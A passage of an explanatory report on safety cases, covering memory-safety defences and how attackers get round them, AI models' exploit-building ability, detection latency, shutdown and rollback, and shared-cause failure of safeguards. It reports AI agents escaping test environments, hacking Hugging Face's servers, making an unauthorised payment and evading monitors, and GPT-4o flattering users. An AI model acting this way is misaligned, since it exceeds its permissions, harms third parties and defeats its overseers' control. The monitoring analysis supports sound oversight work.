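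Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything stored in areas meant for data, so attackers can't simply send in their own code. They reuse the program's code instead. Hovav Shacham's *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) generalised this method, showing that fragments of a standard library, run in a chosen order, can carry out any computation. This contradicted the assumption behind the defence that harmful behaviour needs foreign code.

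Address randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable positions, so attackers don't know where to find the pieces of code they need. In 2004 Shacham and colleagues attacked a system with 65,536 possible positions and needed 216 seconds on average. A modern system might have 2²⁸ positions, and an attack at the same rate would take about ten days. But a second flaw that leaks a single address can make guessing unnecessary. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes a newer class of attack that obtains such secrets through speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead on a guess about what the program will do.

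Control-flow integrity restricts a program to the jumps that its code could legitimately make. Attackers can still work within the permitted jumps, or change only data, such as the field that marks a user as an administrator. Sandboxing applies least privilege by running the riskiest part of a program, such as the code that displays web pages, with very few permissions. An attacker who takes over that part needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

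With memory tagging, the hardware attaches a small tag to each piece of memory and to each reference to it, and blocks any access where the tags differ. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Swift and Rust prevent memory errors by rejecting the faulty code or by stopping the program before it writes in the wrong place.

| Defence | Wide use began | First general way round | What it still achieves |
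|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 2002 (invented 1998) | 2000: avoiding or learning the secret | Stops simple overflows into a return address |
| Non-executable memory | 2004 in Windows | 1997: reusing library functions; 2007: reusing fragments | Stops attackers from directly running code they send |
| Address randomisation | 2005 in Linux, 2007 in Windows | 2004: guessing; also leaked addresses | Usually forces attackers to find a leak first |
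| Sandboxing of browsers | 2008 in Chrome | 2012: chaining a second flaw | Confines an attacker who has only one flaw |
| Control-flow integrity | 2014 in Windows | 2005: changing only data; 2014: using permitted jumps | Makes reusing code much harder |
| Memory tagging | 2023 as an option on Google's Pixel phones, 2025 by default on iPhones | 2024: leaking tags on Pixels; 2026: a data-only attack on Macs | Catches many overflows and use-after-free errors as they happen |
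| Memory-safe languages | 1995 (Java), 2021 (Rust in Android) | None within the safe part of the language | Removes memory errors from that part |

Researchers had published ways around four of the seven defences before those defences were in wide use. Vendors deployed them anyway, which made sense because a defence that experts can beat may still stop most attacks. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) found in *Eternal War in Memory* that real attacks had shown every protection then deployed could be defeated. That finding does not establish how often the protections work. *The never ending war in the stack* (2020) went further and declared that attacks through processor caches were the end of address randomisation. Measurements from 2026, described below, suggest that this was too pessimistic.

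Most of these defences work by crashing the program, so an attack causes an outage instead of giving the attacker control. That is a good trade for a browser tab but could be a bad one for software that runs a ventilator, where someone has to plan in advance for what happens when the program stops.

### Removing a class of flaw or raising the attacker's effort

The first six defences in the table mostly make an attack longer, less reliable or more expensive. Memory-safe languages instead prevent some kinds of flaw. If the compiler works correctly, code in the safe part of Rust can't write past the end of a buffer, however skilled or patient the attacker is. A developer can therefore claim in a safety case that a whole class of flaw is absent without estimating anyone's skill or budget. Treatment with solvent and detergent similarly protected patients from enveloped viruses that nobody had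 identified.

Google's Android team has the best evidence of what memory-safe languages achieve. According to Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. Google had put the share at 76% in 2019. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in share over those years was not only due to other flaws becoming more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code in place.

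The Android team has found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One case is too few to estimate the Rust rate precisely. If flaws turn up at random, the true rate could be as high as about 0.95 per million (at 95% confidence), which is still about a thousand times lower than for C and C++. A larger doubt is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they have found only a tenth of them, the rate would be hundreds of times lower.

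Rust also lets programmers switch off some checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. The team has found one memory vulnerability, whereas those lines would contain about 200 if they were as error-prone as C.

That vulnerability was a buffer overflow in a library for reading images, which the team caught before release. Android's memory allocator had placed guard pages, areas of memory that no program may touch, around the buffer, so the overflow would have caused a crash and could not have been exploited. Here a defence that makes bugs harder to exploit covered a gap in one meant to remove a whole class of bugs. But Android's crash reports didn't show clearly that an overflow was responsible, which slowed the team's response.

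Fewer flaws also make the other defences stronger, because attackers often have to chain several flaws together. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in each of three components, and each component has a 50% chance of containing a usable one. The chance that the attack is possible is then 12.5%. If the chance per component falls tenfold, to 5%, the chance that the attack is possible falls a thousandfold, to 1 in 8,000. This calculation assumes that the components' flaws are independent, which may not be true, as a later section explains.

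Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors, in which the code runs as written but implements the wrong rule. A memory-safe login page can still let people in without a password. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found logic errors in widely used cryptography libraries, one of which let attackers bypass a check on certificates. The model also found a memory error in an unsafe part of a "memory-safe" program that separates customers' virtual machines, though it couldn't turn that error into a working attack.

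Cost used to be the main objection to removing flaws at the source. Rewriting old software is still expensive, but at Google new code written in Rust has been cheaper to maintain than code in C++. Vander Stoep reports that medium and large changes in Rust were undone about a quarter as often as those in C++, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Google's engineers had several years to learn Rust, so a company just starting to use it may not see the same savings.

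### How AI changed the cost of an attack in 2026

A defence that only makes an attack take more work is worth as much as that work costs the attacker. If it adds 200 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, the attack costs $30,000 more, which is enough to deter many criminals. If an AI system can do the same work for $2,000, the defence has lost more than nine-tenths of its value, even though nobody has found a new way round it.

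Carlini and colleagues, who are mostly researchers at Anthropic, describe costs in that range. Mythos Preview built an attack on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by combining several known flaws, in under a day and for less than $2,000. A thousand runs searching for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old bug that could be used to crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

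The ability to exploit software flaws rose abruptly between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. Epoch AI also concluded from a combined index of cyber benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a big jump in this ability.

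*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection the standard defences still give against AI agents. The researchers gave agents 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, all of which developers had already fixed. Each agent had two hours to use each flaw to gain unauthorised control, with the main defences switched off. The researchers then switched on defences such as address randomisation and a sandbox inside the JavaScript engine, and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved.

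| Model | Solved without defences | Solved again with defences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| Four weaker models together | 38 | 0 | 100% |

The defences still work, even against attack methods that researchers published many years ago, but they work less well against stronger models. They cut GPT-5.4's successes by a factor of 18 and Mythos Preview's by a factor of only 3.5, so a developer who had measured them against the weaker model would have greatly overestimated how well they protect against the stronger one.

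These figures probably overstate the effect of the defences. Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks an agent had already solved, and an agent that succeeded partly by luck might have failed the second time even without defences. Two hours is also a short time for a determined attacker. In a longer run without defences, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within 30 minutes.

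Layered defences held against Mythos Preview's remote attacks on the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It succeeded only when it started with an ordinary account on the machine and chained two to four flaws together.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old overflow in another operating system, FreeBSD, that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers. It wrote a working exploit without human help. Carlini and colleagues would have expected a canary to stop the exploit, but FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with arrays of text characters, and this buffer held integers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's position. Canaries are a general safeguard, but whoever chose the setting had assumed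 where overflows would happen. A reviewer should ask for evidence that a defence is active on each exposed path, not merely that the product includes it.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work through "friction rather than hard barriers" to weaken most against AI. They count randomising the kernel's position as a hard barrier, which is doubtful, since their own report describes Mythos Preview getting past it by using a second flaw to learn the position. It is better to think of the position as a secret that protects the kernel only until something leaks it, and AI has made leaks easier to find.

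AI has also shortened the time users have to install a fix. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview pick 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones in Linux, and it built working attacks for more than half of those. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found a tool designed to automate turning fixes into attacks. General hardening matters most just after a fix is published, because it protects machines whose owners haven't installed the fix yet.

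There are many more fixes to install. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release. Defenders found many of these flaws. According to Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, Firefox's April release fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview, over 20 times its monthly average.

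Attacks have increased as well. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found almost 100% growth in exploitation. Attackers with twice as many flaws to choose from could attack twice as often even if each defence worked as well as before, so this growth doesn't prove that the defences are failing.

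Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, tools that feed random input to a program until it crashes. That seems plausible for a browser that updates itself, but much less plausible for a hospital scanner whose maker no longer issues updates.

### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes the most ambitious recent attempt to raise attackers' costs. Apple spent five years developing the system and released it with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It combines memory allocators that separate different types of data, an improved form of memory tagging, and measures to keep the tags secret. The processor checks tags continuously in the kernel and more than 70 system processes.

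Neighbouring pieces of memory always get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails every time. An attacker who aims at memory elsewhere has to match its tag. Arm's design has 16 possible tags, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16, and three in a row are right about once in 4,096 attempts. Each wrong guess crashes the app and leaves a record. The tags therefore have to stay secret, and Apple notes that researchers have already extracted tags from Google's Pixel phones through speculative execution.

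Apple's attack team tried to rebuild real attacks from the previous three years, including six that the company charts step by step, and could not make any of them work by swapping in new flaws. The team also tried recent flaws that it thought most likely to survive. This is a better test than most vendors publish, although Apple both designed the defence and judged the result. Apple says that some errors get through, such as an overflow that stays inside a single piece of memory, because everything there has the same tag. Its stated aim was to make spyware "immensely more expensive and difficult" to develop and maintain.

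In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack on a Mac's kernel that worked despite this protection. One of its researchers found the two flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find them and develop the attack, but Calif credits human experts with the difficult part, getting past the new defence. The attack changed only data, the method researchers had described in 2005. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) say in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that Apple had released fixes by late July. iTnews later reported in *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* that researchers had got past the protection on iPhones too.

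Calif's attack needed an account on the Mac, two suitable flaws and a team of specialists, so it doesn't refute Apple's claim that attacks have become harder. It does show that an attack could still take a small team with a strong model only six days. Apple could fix the two flaws, but those fixes wouldn't prevent other data-only attacks.

Apple had judged the expense against mercenary spyware. In 2025 it wrote that this spyware, which costs millions of dollars and targets very few people, was the source of the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* reported that criminals were using spyware of this grade against ordinary users and accounted for most of the detections in one security report. A safety case that assumed criminals could not afford such attacks would have been out of date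 within 14 months.

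## Detecting, stopping and reversing harm: shutdown, rollback and recall

When the defences fail, the damage depends on how quickly people respond. They have to notice the harm, decide to act, stop the system and undo what they can. The time until someone able to act recognises the harm is called the detection latency. Shutdown is useful against unidentified hazards because it works whatever the system was doing wrong, but it prevents only the harm that would have come afterwards. Rollback can repair some of the harm already done, though some can't be undone.

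Let t₁ to t₄ be the times to notice, decide, stop and restore. (The first three add up to the T in the earlier risk formula.) If the system does a dollars of repairable harm and b dollars of irreparable harm each day, then

loss = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) × [a × (1 − r) + b] + t₄ × c

where r is the share of repairable harm that rollback recovers, and c is the daily cost of doing without the system during the repairs.

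The company agent from the earlier example did $2,000 of harm a day for 5.1 days, or $10,200. Suppose the company needed 4 days to notice, 1 day to decide and 0.1 days to stop the agent. An instant off switch would have prevented 2% of the harm, while noticing twice as fast would have prevented 39%. Suppose also that a quarter of the harm was irreparable. A rollback that recovers 70% of the rest would reduce the loss to $4,845, and a perfect rollback would still leave $2,550. If the agent is out of use for two days during repairs, and doing without it costs $3,000 a day, that adds $6,000, which is more than the $4,845 left after the partial rollback.

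### Steady harm and harm that doubles

This formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. Some harm accelerates, for example when each compromised computer helps to compromise others. The table compares two faults that each affect 100 accounts in the first hour. The first affects another 100 every hour, while the second's total doubles every hour.

| Hours until the system stops | Accounts affected by steady harm | Accounts affected by doubling harm |
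|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 8 | 800 | 12,800 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 204,800 |

After two hours nobody could tell the two faults apart from the totals. Stopping after 11 hours instead of 12 spares 100 accounts in the steady case and 102,400 in the doubling case. (No fault doubles for ever, since it eventually runs out of accounts.)

An alarm set to a fixed level of harm has the same problem. If it goes off at x accounts and people need a further s hours to decide and stop the system, the final total is

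steady harm: x + h × s

doubling harm: x × 2^(s/D)

where h is the number of new accounts per hour and D is the doubling time in hours. With an alarm at 100 accounts and 2.5 hours to respond, the steady fault reaches 350 accounts. A fault that doubles hourly reaches about 566, and one that doubles every ten minutes would reach 3.3 million. A company can measure its own response time in a drill, but it can't measure the doubling time of a hazard that nobody has identified. A claim that staff would stop the system "in time" therefore contains a guess about speed.

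### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the fault to new code that Knight had installed incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function. The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent over 4 million orders to the market.

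Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts.

According to Quimbee's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. As one attempted fix, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old function there too. People who misunderstand a fault can easily make it worse by undoing the wrong change.

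Stopping the orders did not determine Knight's final loss either. According to the regulator's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight then held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It still had to close those positions at whatever price the market offered, and restoring the old software could not cancel the trades.

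Two of the controls Knight lacked would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. One would have compared the orders leaving the system with the orders entering it, and shown about 19,000 going out for each one coming in. The other would have stopped trading automatically when the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. If it had done so after five minutes, and the loss had accumulated evenly, Knight would have lost about $51 million. The firm had financial limits but had not connected them to the system that sent orders.

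The SEC also criticised how Knight reviewed its safeguards. Knight's staff had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that each worked as intended, without focusing on what might happen if the order system malfunctioned. Reviewers of safety cases can make the same mistake.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is a stronger case for rollback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

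OpenAI therefore took about three days to notice the problem, less than a day to decide on a rollback and another day to restore the old model. That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback did not help anyone who had already quit a job or sent an angry letter with the withdrawn model's encouragement.

People at OpenAI had identified flattery as a risk and had been discussing it for a while, but none of the company's launch tests tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the small number of users who had tried the update liked it. People tend to like being flattered, so this limited trial made the company more confident in a faulty model.

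### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents left the isolated test environment and, from about 10 July, compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the monitoring systems had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

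The nine-day figure also understates the delay. A team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, and the company repaired the affected system and resumed the tests. By 8 July agents were online again. The leaders handling the July response had not understood what the earlier sightings meant. Counting from late May, detection took about eight weeks, and during that time OpenAI restored the service without removing the hazard.

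OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had used the findings of its investigation to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitors would catch other kinds.

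OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic also paused some of its training to add real-time monitoring, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

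These arrangements were soon tested, on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, someone should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

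Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since improving its controls in August. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reported that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause lasted nearly 100 times as long as the escape. OpenAI abandoned the training of the model involved.

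In November OpenAI described a central stopping system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. This is good design, because people will notice the interruption if the system breaks. A system like this could have saved more than two hours in September if someone had promptly decided to intervene, but it would have saved very little in July, when most of the time passed before anyone noticed the problem.

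Shutdown does not help if the harm is discovered months later. In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September, at least 67 days later. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

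An OpenAI agent also got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The average time taken to detect these incidents is shorter than the true average, because it leaves out the incidents nobody has discovered yet, which include the slowest to find.

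### What a monitor looks for

A monitor can detect only problems that affect what it measures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accurately puts its fixed tests under the heading "Measuring known risks". The company also builds new tests from failures it has seen. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote tests based on what had gone wrong. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This approach protects well against the same failure and closely similar ones.

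Other signals depend less on listing problems in advance. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood deteriorates, then assess whether the model caused it. Such conversations are roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behaviour. If 1% of ordinary conversations contain a breach, a reviewer would read about 100 of them to find one, or about 50 of those that the signal picks out. This modestly reduces the reviewer's work. But the signal would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, since flattery tends to improve people's mood.

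Simple counts can be effective alarms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. An alarm on the number of edits would have gone off almost at once, even if nobody knew what the posts were for. Counting orders would have worked for Knight too. But counts catch only faults that produce unusually high activity, and the single payment on 26 June would hardly have changed any total.

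General monitors also raise more false alarms. Suppose the company agent does 20,000 tasks a day, of which two are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. It produces about 202 alerts a day, of which only about one in 112 is for a harmful task. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 17 hours a day. The company can reduce the load by restricting the monitor to familiar patterns of harm, but the monitor is then much less likely to detect an unfamiliar one.

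The alternative is to pause first and investigate afterwards. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that would occur during an investigation, and c the cost of a pause. Pausing at once is worthwhile if

p × H > c

With p = 1/112 and a pause that costs $100, pausing is worthwhile only if H exceeds $11,200. Leaving the agent running for an hour while someone investigates its ordinary fault risks about $83, so the company should let it run. If the alert might mean that the agent is about to publish the customer database, the company should pause it immediately. Nobody knows H for an unidentified hazard, so whoever sets the rule has to assume a value.

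OpenAI's time limits are a compromise, since the activity continues during the investigation but staff have to justify letting it continue any longer. The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, not counting the time the monitor takes to detect anything. In that hour, harm that doubles once a day grows by 3%, while harm that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold.

### Deleted records and leaked data

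Rollback needs a saved copy from before the harm began. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and finds out after 67 days that an agent has been deleting records, the records deleted earliest are missing from every remaining backup. Backups must be kept for longer than the harm takes to detect, and nobody knows how long that is for an unidentified hazard.

Rolling back also destroys good work. Restoring all the agent's files to their state 5.1 days earlier would undo 102,000 tasks to remove about ten harmful ones. A log of every change lets staff reverse only the harmful changes, but they first have to identify them.

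Whether a leak can be reversed depends on what was leaked. In one OpenAI incident, a model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, according to TechSpot. The owner of a token can cancel it, which makes every copy useless. OpenAI's agents also leaked 53 private images from ChatGPT users, according to a Fortune headline on the page of Kahn's article. A website can delete its copy of an image, but nobody can find out who else has saved one.

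Deaths cannot be reversed, so r is zero for them. In a safety case concerned mainly with loss of life, rollback cannot count as a benefit, and shutdown can count only for the deaths that would have occurred if the system had kept running.

### Product recalls and published models

Makers of physical goods have long experience of recalling dangerous products. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that recalls had corrected about 65% of the affected products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The overall figure is higher because shops and warehouses can easily return unsold stock. The remaining danger is probably smaller than the 6% suggests, since people will have thrown away many of the products without telling anyone.

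Car makers do better at recalls because governments keep registers of owners. In a 2011 report, the US Government Accountability Office put the average completion rate for vehicle recalls at about 65%, so roughly a third of recalled cars went unrepaired, though some of those may have been scrapped.

A maker that can still control its product remotely can disable units that a recall fails to recover. In 2016 Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire. By December it had recovered about 93% of those sold in the United States, and it then issued a software update that prevented the remaining phones from charging.

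An AI model that runs only on the developer's computers is easier to recall than any of these. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for all its users in about a day without asking them to do anything. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this advantage. Nobody keeps a register of owners, copying costs almost nothing, and many users would rather keep the model. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time of the GPT-4o update that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model.

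Developers can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and they kept circulating despite Meta's requests to remove them.

Publishing a model's weights may help people notice faults sooner, because outside researchers can examine the model. This is a fair argument for openness when the likely harms are small or slow. But if the researchers find something dangerous, the developer can only warn people and publish a better version. A safety case for an open model should therefore not rely on the developer to shut the model down or roll it back.

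### Legal duties to shut a system down

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of a large AI model before they began training it. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The requirement included modified versions only if they were under the developer's control, so it would not have covered published copies. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers' use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing among other things that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

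California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not require developers to build an off switch. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the deadline runs from discovery, if a company takes ten weeks to discover an incident, the state may not hear about it until twelve weeks after it happened.

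The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, a power that took effect in August 2026. The Act also requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. That duty was due to apply from August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. Reviewers will need to check which date applies to a given system.

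The Hugging Face incident prompted new proposals in the United States. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave control of shutdowns with the companies. Critics of both approaches point out that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure stops them. They add that the developer may not control all of those centres.

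Financial law is more specific about what the switch must do. The American rule that Knight broke, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Regulators can write such rules because almost any trading fault increases exposure in dollars. AI regulators have no comparable quantity to limit, so they mostly have to let a person decide when to stop a system. Even a well-written rule needs to be enforced before the accident, though. Knight's $12 million penalty came after the fault had already cost it about 40 times as much.

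Stan reports that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 directing California's officials to work towards an off switch for the most capable models and to test it regularly. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed two days later.

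## Checking whether several safeguards would fail together

A developer whose shutdown switch may fail can add other safeguards, such as a payment limit and backups. Engineers call this defence in depth. Each layer should prevent or limit the harm even if the others fail. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are the conditions that defeat each layer and an accident happens when the holes line up.

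For two layers A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The probability that safeguards A and B both fail is the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B fails when A has failed. If B is no more likely to fail when A has failed, the two are independent. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed will fail together once in a million. If B fails whenever A does, they will fail together once in 1,000, and B adds no protection.

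Engineers can multiply failure rates to get figures that no test could give them, as with the limit for Mars samples. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) notes that American regulators want each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail at most once in a billion hours.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual safeguards can give a badly wrong figure for the chance that they all fail. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a reading of four failed engines as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged every engine, and they restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash cloud. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards.

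### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have used a simple model of shared causes since the 1970s. Let p be the chance that a layer fails on demand, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures whose cause disables the other layer too. Then

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

With p = 1/1,000 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 and separate failures contribute 0.0009² = 0.00000081. The total is about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than one in a million. A third layer exposed to the same shared causes would reduce the total by less than 1%, whereas cutting β to 0.01 would reduce it to about one in 91,000.

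A reviewer needs evidence for β, the fraction of one layer's failures in which the other layer also fails. Suppose one layer has failed 29 times and the other worked each time. Then β is probably below 10%, because with a higher β the chance of seeing no shared failures in 29 would be less than 5% (0.9^29 = 0.047). But at one failure per 1,000 demands, collecting that evidence takes about 29,000 demands. The record also includes only shared causes that have already occurred, so estimating β requires anticipating others.

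Whatever the value of β, the layers can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. For the two layers above, that limit is once in 1,000.

### When one cause reaches every barrier

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and its backup diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, far higher than the roughly 6 metres the plant's owner had prepared for. Only one of the plant's 13 generators could still supply power, and three reactors overheated and melted.

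One flood could reach nearly all the generators, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each generator failed one time in 100, the chance of losing a given 12 would have been 1 in 10²⁴. Two of the lost generators were air-cooled and stayed dry, but the water ruined the switchgear that distributed their power. Someone counting generators would have counted those two as extra protection, but might have spotted the problem by listing what each generator needed to deliver power.

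American regulators had encountered a subtler dependence between safeguards in the 1960s. They counted on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, as the last independent barrier, which would hold the radioactive material even if the cooling failed and the fuel melted. Then companies applied to build much larger reactors. An hour after shutdown, nuclear fuel still gives off about 1.5% of the heat it produces at full power. That is about 10 megawatts for a reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat, and nearly 40 for one producing 2,500.

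In 1966 the regulators' advisers warned that molten fuel from a large reactor could melt through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. A task force reported in 1967 that emergency cooling made this unlikely, but conceded that the containment might not hold if the cooling failed. One barrier's failure could therefore cause the next to fail. Regulators shifted their focus to preventing the fuel from melting.

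The containment lost its independence because the reactor inside had grown, though nobody had weakened the containment itself. An AI developer may have the same problem if it replaces a model with a more capable one without updating the safeguards or the evidence that they fail separately.

### Separate teams with the same mistakes

A developer might have separate teams build the layers in the hope of making them independent. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

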